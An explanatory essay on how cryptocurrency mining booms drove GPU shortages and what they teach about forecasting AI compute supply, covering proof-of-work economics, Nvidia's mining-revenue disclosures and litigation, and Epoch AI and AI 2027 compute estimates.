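# What cryptocurrency mining booms and busts teach about forecasting AI compute supply

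## How mining came to compete for computer chips

Cryptocurrency miners use computers to maintain a digital currency's records in exchange for newly issued coins. Bitcoin has worked this way since 2009, and Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, did so from 2015 to 2022. Miners win coins by computing faster than one another, so when a coin's price rises, people want more chips. Three times since 2013, rising prices have led miners to buy graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia and AMD developed mainly for video games. Each time, they bought so many that shops ran out and prices rose far above the manufacturers' prices, and then stopped buying within about two years.

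AI developers buy chips from the same designers and factories as miners, and their demand has also risen faster than new factories can be built. AI Impacts (2023), a research group, estimated that a factory takes three to five years to build and costs $10 billion to $20 billion. Forecasters of AI computing power can therefore study three past cases in which demand jumped suddenly and supply was slow to respond.

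### Proof of work and the difficulty adjustment

A cryptocurrency's ledger is a list of payments copied across many computers. Miners add new payments in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner's machine combines the block's contents with a number, runs the result through a scrambling function (a hash function) and checks whether the output falls below a threshold. Nobody knows a way to work backwards from the output, so the machine has to keep guessing numbers. The first miner to succeed publishes the block and collects a reward of new coins, plus fees from the people making the payments. This process is called proof of work, and the number of guesses per second, for one machine or a whole network, is called the hashrate.

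The threshold moves. Bitcoin's rules aim for one block every ten minutes, and after every 2,016 blocks, about two weeks' worth, the network's computers compare the actual pace with the target and reset the difficulty, which determines how many guesses a block takes on average. Taylor (2017), a computer scientist who traced the history of mining hardware, worked out the result for 2017. At 12.5 bitcoins a block, six blocks an hour and 24 hours a day, all the world's miners together shared 1,800 bitcoins a day. Doubling the number of machines speeds up the blocks for a fortnight at most. After that the difficulty doubles too, and the same 1,800 coins go to twice as many machines. (The reward per block also halves about every four years.)

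A calculation from Taylor's figures shows what this means for one buyer. In July 2017 bitcoin traded at about $2,500, so the 1,800 coins issued each day were worth $4.5 million. The network made about 6 quintillion guesses a second. The Antminer S9, a $2,100 mining machine from the Chinese company Bitmain, made 13.5 trillion a second, or one in every 440,000, so it earned about $10 a day. Its electricity cost $6.35 a day at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and about $1.60 at 5 cents. If the network's guessing rate had doubled while bitcoin stayed at $2,500, the machine would have earned about $5 a day. An owner paying 20 cents would have unplugged it, while one paying 5 cents would have kept it running.

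Economists describe the long-run result with a condition known as free entry. As *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) puts it, hashrate keeps joining a network while mining earns an expected profit and leaves while it makes a loss, until expected revenue equals expected cost. If $R$ is the number of coins paid out per day, $P$ the price of a coin and $c$ the daily cost of one unit of hashrate (electricity plus a share of the purchase price), the hashrate settles at

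$$H = \frac{R \times P}{c}$$

The rules fix $R$, so if $c$ stays constant, doubling the coin price doubles the amount of hardware that miners can profitably run. In practice, $c$ falls when better chips arrive and rises when miners bid up the price of graphics cards.

The hashrate takes time to reach its new level because manufacturers have to make and deliver more machines. Until those arrive, every machine already running earns far more than it costs, and miners who get hardware early collect most of the gain. Taylor calculated that, at the average growth in difficulty up to 2017 (13.7% every two weeks), a machine earned more than 56% of its lifetime coins in its first three months. That gave miners a good reason to pay well over the list price for a card they could have immediately, but it also made the purchase a gamble. At that growth rate, a machine earns about 8.4 times as much over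 its lifetime as in its first two weeks. For the S9, that is about $1,200 before electricity at a constant bitcoin price. The machine cost $2,100, so to recover the purchase price, buyers needed bitcoin to go up or difficulty to grow more slowly.

Ethereum had the same structure, with a block about every 13 seconds and a small adjustment of the difficulty at each one. The difficulty and time of every block are public, so anyone can estimate a network's hashrate by dividing the difficulty by the time between blocks. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) made hourly estimates for six networks this way in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*. AI developers publish no comparable data about the chips they run.

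### Why Bitcoin left GPUs behind and Ethereum did not

People mined the first bitcoins on the ordinary processors of home computers. Software for mining on GPUs appeared in the autumn of 2010, and in June 2011 some miners moved to FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure after buying them. The first mining ASIC, a chip that can only solve Bitcoin's puzzle, arrived in January 2013. Taylor found that one early ASIC was 40 times more energy-efficient than AMD's Radeon HD 7970, a leading GPU of the time, even though its manufacturing process was about ten years older. By 2017 the gap had grown to 8,000 times.

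After 2013, GPU owners could not compete with ASICs at mining Bitcoin because GPUs use far more energy per operation. Bitcoin's puzzle is a long string of very simple operations. For each one, a GPU has to fetch and decode an instruction, read the data, do the operation and write back the result, whereas an ASIC has a few transistors wired to do only that operation. *EIP-1057*, a proposal to change Ethereum's own puzzle, put the possible efficiency gain from an ASIC at about 1,000 times for Bitcoin.

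Designers of other coins tried to prevent ASIC mining because they feared that a few ASIC makers would control the network. Litecoin, launched in 2011, used a puzzle that needed more memory than Bitcoin's, and in December 2013 existing Bitcoin ASICs were poor at it, according to CoinDesk's *Radeon GPUs in Demand as Litecoin Mining Difficulty Increases*. But the puzzle needed at most 128 kilobytes, which fits easily on a chip beside the arithmetic circuits, and Litecoin ASICs were on sale a few months later.

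Ethereum went much further. Buterin's *The Question of Mining* (2014), written more than a year before the network he co-founded went live, named decentralised mining as the design goal furthest from a solution. Ethereum finally used a different algorithm from the one he sketched there. This algorithm, Ethash, makes each miner keep a dataset of several gigabytes in memory. Xing's *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) explains that each guess takes 64 rounds of reading from the dataset, and that the position of each read depends on the data mixed so far. Memory speed therefore limits mining speed, and a specialised chip needs just as much memory as a GPU. The EIP-1057 proposal put the possible gain from an ASIC at only about two times. When Bitmain brought out an Ethereum miner in 2018, the research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX roughly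 calculated, in *New Ethereum Miner Could be a Game Changer* (2018), that it was 1.4 times as efficient as a high-end GPU.

Sources disagree about how many such machines ended up on the network. EIP-1057 mentions a share of up to 40%, but it argues for replacing Ethash. Kiffer and colleagues, who had no stake in replacing it, judged that ASICs were not prominent. Either way, GPUs stayed profitable on Ethereum until its mining ended, so for seven years the price of ether, Ethereum's coin, helped set the price of gaming cards.

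### From chip design to finished card

A graphics card passes through half a dozen companies before it reaches a gamer or miner. The designer, usually Nvidia or AMD, has no factory, so it pays a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to print many copies of the graphics processor (GPU) on discs of silicon. The foundry is mostly TSMC in Taiwan, and sometimes Samsung in South Korea. AI Impacts puts the time to manufacture a GPU at about three months, assuming the foundry has room for the order. The memory comes from a separate industry, in which Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron account for nearly all sales. A packager cuts the disc into single processors, or dies, mounts each on a base that connects it to a circuit board, and tests it.

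Card makers such as Asus and MSI then put the processor and memory on a board with a cooler and sell the finished cards to distributors, who supply the shops. Some miners bought from companies earlier in this chain. AnandTech's *From $600 to $55* describes how miners without close ties to the GPU manufacturers had to buy from retailers, where they competed with gamers for mid-range cards.

Bitcoin miners use ASICs, whose designers, including Bitmain, order from the same foundries as Nvidia and AMD. A Bitcoin boom therefore takes up foundry capacity without directly reducing retail stocks of graphics cards. Ether booms reduced those stocks first, and foundry orders rose only after card makers' demand had passed back up the supply chain.

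TSMC makes the processors for both leading AI chips and gaming cards, but the two are packaged differently. Leading AI chips use stacked memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the packager must mount right beside the processor. Most of them need TSMC's method for doing this, called CoWoS. Server builders take the place of card makers, and cloud companies order in bulk without going through retailers.

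One mining product used these scarcer parts. Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a 2021 card with no display output, had a TSMC-made processor, high-bandwidth memory and, as Xing notes, the same core architecture as the A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip. It sold for $4,000 to $5,000. Nvidia enabled only 4,480 of the processor's cores, compared with 6,912 in an A100, so it may well have used some of these cards to sell faulty dies. A miner who bought one therefore did not necessarily take an A100 away from an AI laboratory.

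### The three waves

Litecoin reached $53.15 in November 2013, according to CoinDesk's *Litecoin's Price Tops $50 to Set New All-Time High*, the same month that bitcoin peaked at $1,242. AMD's graphics cards were better than Nvidia's at Litecoin's puzzle, and demand from miners pushed up their prices. The top model, the Radeon R9 290X, had gone on sale at $549. By February 2014 it cost $900, according to PC Perspective's *AMD Radeon R9 290X Hits $900 on Newegg* (2014). When IBTimes' *Increased Demand from Litecoin Miners Boosts AMD Graphics Card Prices* reported the same price, a litecoin was worth only $16.13, so the cards were most expensive after the coin had lost more than two-thirds of its value. Better machines ended this wave of Litecoin mining on GPUs. In April 2014 the Chinese firm Innosilicon was selling a Litecoin ASIC that made guesses about twice as fast as an R9 290X on a twentieth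 of the power, and The Register's *It's spade sellers who REALLY make a killing in a gold rush* (2014) advised owners of GPU rigs to sell them on eBay.

Ether rose from under $10 on 1 January 2017 to more than $400 on 12 June, then fell to $133 by mid-July, according to Cryptonewz's *GPU Miners Hit Secondhand Market as Ether Price Gains Taper Off* (2017). Miners had bought mid-range gaming cards (the Radeon RX 480 and 580 and the GeForce GTX 1060), and Vice's *Etherium Miners Are Selling Their Graphics Cards* reported that they began selling them that summer. Nvidia had launched its first mining-only card on 19 June, a week after ether's June peak. Ether recovered and climbed to about $1,400 in January 2018, and street prices for GPUs reached as much as double the list price. The boom ended during 2018, when ether lost more than 90% of its value. AnandTech found a mining motherboard on sale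 for about $60, down from $250 to $320 over the winter.

**2020–22.** Ether rose from about $130 at the start of 2020 to a peak of about $4,800 in November 2021. This time miners wanted nearly every recent card, especially Nvidia's RTX 30 series, and in February 2021 Nvidia announced a second line of mining-only products, the CMP cards. According to AI Impacts, GPU prices reached four times the list price that year. Ether then fell to about $1,000 in June 2022, and miners started to sell their cards. Used RTX 3080s, which had a list price of $699, were offered for $523 (Tom's Hardware, *Crypto Miners Start Dumping GPUs, RTX 3080s Listed for $523*). On 15 September 2022 Ethereum abandoned proof of work, a change known as the Merge, and GPUs could no longer be used to mine ether. Ethereum's developers had announced the change years in advance and postponed it repeatedly, so everyone in the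 trade knew that this demand would end but not when.

Mining was only one of the pressures on chip supply during the third wave. The pandemic kept people at home, and the number of PC gamers grew from 1.5 billion to 1.75 billion in 2020. At the same time, carmakers and electronics firms were short of nearly every kind of chip, for reasons that had little to do with cryptocurrency. AI Impacts oversimplifies by attributing the fourfold prices to the crypto bubble. Kiffer and colleagues cite an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least a tenth of the GPUs made between October 2020 and March 2022. That is a lot of extra demand for an industry that cannot add capacity quickly, but it means other buyers got most of the cards.

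## What a forecast of AI compute supply assumes

The estimate of how many GPUs went to Ethereum miners in the third wave concerns a flow, the cards that factories turned out over eighteen months. A forecast of AI compute concerns a stock, the installed base: all the AI chips in working use on a given date. Forecasters get from one to the other with the same bookkeeping, whether or not they write it down:

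$$S_{t+1} = S_t \times (1 - r) + N \times p$$

$S_t$ is this year's installed base and $S_{t+1}$ is next year's. The retirement rate $r$ is the fraction of this year's base that owners switch off for good during the year. $N$ is the number of new chips that makers ship that year, and $p$ is the average computing power of a new chip.

### Units and definitions

AI chips differ so much in speed that a raw count means little. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates a chip's value in H100e by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can do per second, on paper, by the H100's figure, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as the H100, so a million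 of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

A chip's rated speed is a rough guide to the useful work it can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for inference (running trained models) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster estimating how many AI agents the world can run would therefore get a very different growth rate from one counting operations.

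Retirement looks like a minor term, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its totals on the ground that growth swamps it. A short derivation shows when that is safe. Suppose every chip lasts $L$ years and yearly additions, in H100e, grow by a factor $g$. The share of the base that retires in a year is then

$$r = \frac{g - 1}{g^L - 1}$$

Epoch AI puts a chip's working life at three to six years. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the retirement rate $r$ is about 10% for a three-year life and under 1% for a six-year life, because nearly all the chips in use are young. If additions stop growing, $r$ rises to $1/L$, which is 33% for a three-year life and 17% for a six-year life. So forecasters can ignore retirement during a boom, but it becomes one of the largest terms in the forecast afterward.

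Epoch AI counts chips as shipped once makers have delivered them, even if they aren't running yet. By the end of 2025 makers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. Two forecasts are directly comparable only if both count delivered chips or both count running ones.

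### Extending a trend

The quickest method is to fit a growth rate to past totals and extrapolate it, without estimating the separate terms. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost had doubled every year. If those trends continue, the largest system of 2030 would need two million chips and cost about $200 billion. Together, the two rates imply that performance per dollar rose about 26% a year.

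Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total stock of computing capacity across all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions to that stock had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100s. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to the same rate. Over three years, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies a quantity by 36 and 2.5-fold growth by 16, and fitting a trend line to past data is no basis for choosing between the two rates.

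### Building up from factory inputs

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It splits growth in new compute into growth in the area of silicon that chipmakers can turn into finished AI chips and growth in performance per unit of area.

To forecast chip area, Dean looked at the three main inputs: silicon wafers, advanced packaging (mostly TSMC's CoWoS) and high-bandwidth memory. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced wafer production in 2023, so Dean expected no wafer shortage before 2028. Packaging and memory were tighter. Makers of both had expanded about 2.5-fold in 2024 but planned only about 1.6-fold growth a year after that. Dean guessed that they would beat their plans and double capacity each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and use taller stacks of memory. That gave 1.65-fold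 growth in area a year. Performance per unit of area had been growing 1.35-fold a year, and multiplying the two rates gives total growth of a little over 2.2-fold a year.

Unlike a fitted line, this method gives a physical reason for each growth rate, but its result still depends heavily on one guess. If packaging and memory capacity had grown at the planned 1.6-fold, the same arithmetic would give 1.8-fold growth a year, or about sixfold over three years instead of elevenfold. The 1.35 figure is also extrapolated from a trend.

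### Working back from revenue or spending

Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI chips but does not regularly publish how many it sells. Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing each quarter's revenue among chip models, based on executives' remarks to investors, and then dividing each model's share by its estimated average price. The revenue was $111 billion for the nine months to October 2025.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The 15% error for Blackwell is respectable for a new product, but it probably comes from the price estimates and the split of revenue between generations, which are hardest to get right when prices are moving or one generation is replacing another.

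Forecasters can also start from buyers' budgets, which companies announce in advance. Dean took the $80 billion that Microsoft announced for AI spending in 2025, assumed that 70% would go to AI servers, up from 55% the year before, and divided by $23,000 per H100e to get 2.4 million H100e. Epoch AI applied the same idea to the whole industry. The largest cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which together imply 2.2-fold annual growth in compute. But the stock of compute tripled in 2025 with the same growth in spending, so Epoch AI widened its estimate to between two- and threefold. A rising share of budgets going to chips, as Dean assumed for Microsoft, could explain part of the difference, though that share cannot rise indefinitely.

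### From chips back to factories: Epoch AI's components model

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a model that estimates how much factory capacity AI chips used up, because a count of chips does not show how hard they are to make. The model covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips for 2024 and 2025. It includes the same three inputs as Dean's forecast but works in the opposite direction, since Dean estimated the number of chips from factory capacity.

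Epoch AI shifts its estimates of chip sales back in time, because a chip sold in June used factory output in the spring. It assumes that TSMC finishes the wafer about ten weeks before the sale, and that packaging, when the memory is attached, begins about eight weeks before. Since a quarter has thirteen weeks, it assigns ten-thirteenths of the wafers to the previous quarter. For packaging and memory it uses two-thirds. If a company sells 300,000 chips between April and June, wafers for about 231,000 of them and packaging for 200,000 count towards January to March. The lags are averages from industry sources, though Epoch AI gives 12 weeks for wafers elsewhere in its documentation. All of these lags are for chips moving through existing factories.

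Epoch AI then adds chips that companies made but did not sell. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 list $21.4 billion of inventory: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of this to AI chips and converts that value to a number of chips using their manufacturing cost, because accountants value inventory at cost. An H200 costs about $3,480 to make, a small fraction of its selling price. Epoch AI also counts chips left unsold because of export controls. In April 2025 new US restrictions blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China, and the company wrote down $1.9 billion of stock. The write-down corresponds to 600,000 to 700,000 chips, in line with other reports.

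To assign dates to the last wafers and memory of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will sell most of its year-end stock within about a quarter. Epoch AI considers this assumption sensible for Nvidia, whose customers want more chips than they can get, but is less confident in it for AMD, whose sales have been uneven. If demand fell, the same inventory would be a sign of oversupply.

Epoch AI then works out the materials. If $U$ is the number of chips, $d$ the number of chips' worth of silicon that fits on a wafer, $y_d$ the fraction of processors that pass testing and $y_p$ the fraction of packages that survive assembly,

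$$\text{wafers} = \frac{U}{d \times y_d \times y_p}$$

Both yields matter because a good processor is lost when its packaging fails. The calculations for packaging and memory have the same form. The amounts needed per chip can change quickly between generations. For example, 100,000 H100s have 8 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while 100,000 of Nvidia's B300s, from 2025, have 28.8 million. At $15 a gigabyte, the memory cost rises from $120 million to $432 million.

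Finally, Epoch AI divides the amount the four designers used by an estimate of the world's supply. It estimates wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, which was $8.01 billion for the 3-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the market. Epoch AI estimates packaging supply by drawing a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates of capacity, and memory supply by dividing one supplier's sales by that supplier's market share. By these estimates, the designers used about 10% of advanced wafers in 2025, 87% of CoWoS packaging and 90% of high-bandwidth memory, so packaging and memory limited output far more than wafers did.

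These shares are more reliable by year than by quarter. Epoch AI's yearly figures agree well with those of several analysts, though not in every case. For Nvidia's use of packaging in 2024, Epoch AI estimates 187,000 wafers and JP Morgan 192,000, but for Google the estimates are 51,000 and 70,000. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because SemiWiki, one of the sources for the check, supplied some of the capacity figures too. The share not attributed to the four designers can still be informative. At the end of 2024, they accounted for less than two-thirds of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI links the gap to Chinese companies, which were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect.

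### Published forecasts and their figures

According to Dean, Epoch AI's *Can Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that at the start of 2024 Meta and Microsoft each had 150,000 to 600,000 H100e, and Google and Amazon each had 400,000 to 1.4 million. The upper ends of those ranges total 4 million for all four companies. Two years later, Google alone owned about 5 million H100e.

Dean's April 2025 forecast is one of the few to give a number for every term. The figures below are in millions, except for performance and the retirement rate. The last two rows follow from adding each year's new compute to the previous year's total, then subtracting the current year's total.

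| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, counted as H100-sized | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance of each (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| New compute (H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Installed base at year-end (H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Implied retirements (H100e) | – | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Implied retirement rate | – | 13% | 18% | 17% | 0% |

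Rounding probably explains the missing retirements in 2027, and a 17% retirement rate would have lowered the total by only 7 million H100e. The total depends far more on the 60 million H100e of new compute. Dean reached that number partly by raising performance per chip from a trend value of 2.2 to 2.4, expecting that AI companies would by then be using their own models to help design specialised chips. Chips less than a year old would make up 60% of the forecast base, so a delay of a few months in 2027 would remove a large part of it.

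Dean's figure of 18 million lies between Epoch AI's two estimates for the end of 2025, 20 million H100e sold and perhaps 16 million running. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected growth in 2026 to be similar to the threefold growth of 2025. The October estimate of 2.5-fold growth in additions is more cautious. Epoch AI also found signs of further slowing, though they were not statistically significant. It suggested that they may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July. By contrast, Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that the number of Google's TPUs shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. The newer chips were also about 1.2 times as powerful on average, so the total computing power shipped doubled.

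AI developers' compute is the installed base multiplied by their share of it, so none of these totals is that figure. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five leading developers used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025 (the sum of its central estimates), or 38% of the base if 16 million were running. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculated that if two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as chipmakers add supply. Dean's forecast also includes a rising share, with the leading company's compute growing 40-fold by the end of 2027 because the base grows tenfold and the company's share grows fourfold.

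### Five assumptions to test

Whichever method they choose, forecasters take most of the following for granted. The mining booms put each of them under strain.

1. Chips sold are chips used for AI. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's gaming cards and counts its main data-centre chips as AI compute. Sales figures alone do not reveal what buyers do with their chips: Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a close relative of its main AI chip, went to miners.

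2. Prices measure scarcity. Estimates from revenue need a price for every chip, and analysts also treat rising prices as evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI, for instance, links a rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices in 2026 to heavy buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. But in the Litecoin wave, graphics cards were dearest after the coin had crashed.

3. Supply responds within a known time. Eight to ten weeks is a fair allowance for a chip that an existing factory has room to make. If buyers want more than the factories can produce, they have to wait for new production lines or, much longer, for new factories. Dean's forecast depends on packaging and memory makers expanding faster than they had planned.

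4. Orders turn into hardware. Dean converted announced budgets into chips, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's inventory to sell. Buyers can change their minds, as miners did in 2018.

5. The trend continues. Growth in quarterly additions of AI compute has already fallen from sixfold a year to 2.5-fold. Anyone who had fitted a line to miners' purchases in the middle of 2017 or 2021 would have had a good year of data and, within about a year, no customers.

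## Working out who is buying the chips

Nvidia's gaming revenue jumped in 2017, but the company could not tell how much of the money came from gamers. Its cards are sold several times before they reach the people who use them. Huang told investors in 2015 that Nvidia monitored these later sales "literally every day", according to the shareholder complaint summarised in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (2023), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Such monitoring counts cards but does not distinguish miners from gamers.

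Nvidia's accounts made it even harder to tell miners from gamers, because the company classified revenue by each product's intended use. It reported sales of GeForce cards, its gaming line, under Gaming, even when buyers used them to mine ether. It reported sales of the mining-only cards it launched in 2017 under OEM, a small category that otherwise held cheap chips for phones and tablets.

### What Nvidia knew in 2017

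*In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022) gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings on two quarters of 2017. NVIDIA's gaming revenue was 52% higher from May to July than a year earlier, and 25% higher from August to October. During those months, some sales staff, mainly in China, reported that miners were behind much of the extra demand for gaming cards. Other employees could not trace individual cards, so they used assumptions to estimate the effect. Their estimates were high enough to make mining a significant factor in the growth of gaming revenue.

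In the quarterly reports it filed on 23 August and 21 November 2017, Nvidia told investors that cryptocurrency mining was a significant part of OEM sales but did not disclose its contribution to Gaming's growth. The SEC concluded that this gave investors the false impression that mining had little to do with that growth. Nvidia corrected the omission in its annual report of 28 February 2018, after ether had peaked. In May 2022 it agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The fraud provisions that the SEC applied require only negligence, not intent.

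The SEC put no number on "significant", but stock analysts had been estimating mining's share of Gaming revenue throughout the boom. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026), a ruling in the shareholders' lawsuit, gives their highest estimates as 12.6% for May to July 2017, 19.2% for the following quarter and 25.3% for the one after that. Many analysts' estimates were much lower.

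Even a modest share of revenue can be a large share of growth. Suppose revenue is $g$ times what it was a year earlier, and buyers who were absent then account for a share $s$ of it now. Sales to everyone else have grown by a factor of

$$g \times (1 - s)$$

For August to October 2017, $g$ was 1.25. If mining's share was 19.2%, the highest estimate, sales to gamers grew 1%. If it was half that, they grew 13%. Both results assume that the earlier share was zero, which is reasonable because the SEC found that mining had no meaningful effect on Nvidia's demand before that fiscal year. A forecaster who extrapolated the 25% growth rate might therefore have been extrapolating almost entirely from miners' purchases.

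### Rival totals in the shareholder lawsuit

Investors sued Nvidia in December 2018, a month after its shares fell 28.5% in two trading days, accusing Huang of playing down the company's dependence on miners. In August 2017 he had told analysts that mining-only cards brought in about $150 million that quarter and met "the large majority" of miners' demand, while small miners bought GeForce cards "here and there". That November he put the latest quarter's mining revenue at "maybe $70 million", roughly what the mining-only cards had earned in those three months.

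In January 2019, after the boom, analysts at the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) estimated that Nvidia had earned $1.95 billion from mining, against about $602 million that the company had reported for the same period. Gupta Wessler (2024), a law firm acting for the investors, cited this $1.35 billion gap in their Supreme Court brief. Economists at the Prysm Group, whom the investors had hired, put the understatement at about $1.13 billion, according to Kessler Topaz's *Ninth Circuit Revives Crypto Mining Securities Fraud Suit Against NVIDIA*. The two estimates are reasonably close for work done without access to Nvidia's books, although Prysm was working for people who stood to gain from a high number.

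Most of the appeals judges thought Prysm's analysis was reliable enough, alongside RBC's similar result and the accounts of former employees, to let the case proceed. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2023), the dissenting judge objected that the only internal study specifically described in the complaint supported Nvidia, since it indicated that most demand from miners had gone to the mining-only cards. The judges were not settling the facts, because courts take a complaint's plausible allegations as true at that stage.

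The district court redacted Nvidia's internal estimates of sales to miners from its 2026 order, but some of them can still be bounded. For February to April 2018, the judge found that mining-only cards had brought in $289 million and that GeForce sales to miners had brought in less. Gaming revenue that quarter was $1.723 billion, so by Nvidia's estimate, GeForce sales to miners were under 17% of it. The highest outside estimate was 20.7%, but the investors' expert reported that the average analyst's estimate had been well below Nvidia's internal figures. If Nvidia's estimate, which also rested on assumptions, was about right, the highest analyst estimate for that quarter was too high and the typical one was apparently too low.

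Even a complete list of customers would have left some of the uncertainty. Huang pointed out in August 2018 that gamers could mine while they slept, which made it hard to say whether they had bought a card for gaming or mining. He added that miners who could not get mining-only cards had also bought from shops, probably "a great deal".

The lawsuit is close to ending without a verdict on the numbers. The Supreme Court heard the case but dismissed it in December 2024 without deciding it. The district judge let the investors proceed as a class in March 2026, and in September both sides accepted a mediator's proposal to settle for $290 million. The investors' lawyers asked the court for preliminary approval on 24 November 2026, according to BLB&G's *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit* that the hearing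 is set for 4 February 2027, and that Nvidia denies wrongdoing and expects its insurers to pay most of the settlement.

### Nvidia's estimates in 2021

When miners returned, Nvidia tried to make them easier to count. It launched the CMP cards and limited the mining speed of a new gaming card, the RTX 3060. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said the CMP cards would give the company "more visibility" into what miners were spending.

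Kress estimated that Ethereum miners had contributed between $100 million and $300 million in the quarter that had just ended (November 2020 to January 2021). CoinDesk's *Nvidia Estimates Ethereum Miners Contributed 2%-6% of Q4 Revenue* calculated that share from the quarter's $5 billion in revenue. Kress also said that Nvidia could not accurately track how customers used its GPUs. Nvidia had the best sales data in the industry and was already under investigation or in court over its last mining boom, three years earlier, but the top of its estimate was still three times the bottom.

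Nvidia expected the CMP cards to bring in $50 million in their first quarter, but they brought in $155 million, and it forecast $400 million for the next. These sales can be counted exactly, but they are only a minimum for miners' spending. Gaming revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $2.76 billion, and Kress said that mining had helped, "although it is hard to determine to what extent" (quoted in The Block's *Nvidia*, 2021).

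### Jon Peddie Research's quarter of shipments

Jon Peddie Research, a firm that has tracked graphics cards since the 1980s, avoided the problem of identifying buyers by counting PCs. Its method uses the attach rate, the number of graphics cards sold per PC sold. Gamers mostly buy a card with or for a PC, whereas a miner puts many cards on one bare motherboard. If the attach rate rises above its normal trend, the excess is a measure of mining. With $a$ as the current rate and $a_0$ as the normal one, the miners' share of cards is

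$$s = 1 - \frac{a_0}{a}$$

Peddie, in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, estimated that about 25% of the cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021 went to miners and speculators. That was about 700,000 cards, worth about $500 million. ("AIB" stands for add-in board, the trade's name for a graphics card.)

Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought 700,000 graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021, or 25% of the cards in its model. The model covered high-end and midrange cards, which miners wanted most, and left out workstations and notebooks. If 700,000 is 25% of that group, the group contained about 2.8 million cards. The firm counted 11.8 million cards shipped that quarter, as Dow reported in *Graphic Add-In Board shipments Lift-off in Q1'2021*, so miners and speculators bought only 6% of the total. HotHardware's *Cryptocurrency Miners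 Hoarded $500M Worth Of Graphics Cards In Q1* nevertheless reported that they had taken about a quarter of all card shipments. A forecaster who applied that share to the total would have estimated that they bought nearly 3 million cards, about four times Peddie's figure.

The estimate also depends on the normal attach rate, which nobody can observe during a boom. Peddie wrote that the rate had fallen to 25% and had recently jumped to 50%. Miners' share would be a quarter if the normal rate was 37.5%, but a half if it was 25%.

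Changes in PC sales also affect the result. According to Dow, desktop processor shipments fell 23.1% from the previous quarter while card shipments rose 7.1%, so the ratio of cards to processors rose 39%. If processor shipments had held steady, the ratio would have risen 7%. These figures cover the whole market, not just Peddie's group, but they suggest that much of the jump came from PC makers selling fewer machines. Dow also thought that people stuck at home had added to demand, and a gamer who puts a new card in an old PC raises the attach rate just as a miner does. Peddie acknowledged that the model was less precise than in 2017 because parts were short everywhere.

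The $500 million figure may also be too low. It works out to about $714 per card for 700,000 cards, while Dow's total of $12.5 billion for 11.8 million cards implies an average of $1,059, even with the cheap ones included. The $714 may be closer to list prices than to what people were paying. Peddie had said in the same article that prices were moving too fast to put a value on miners' purchases.

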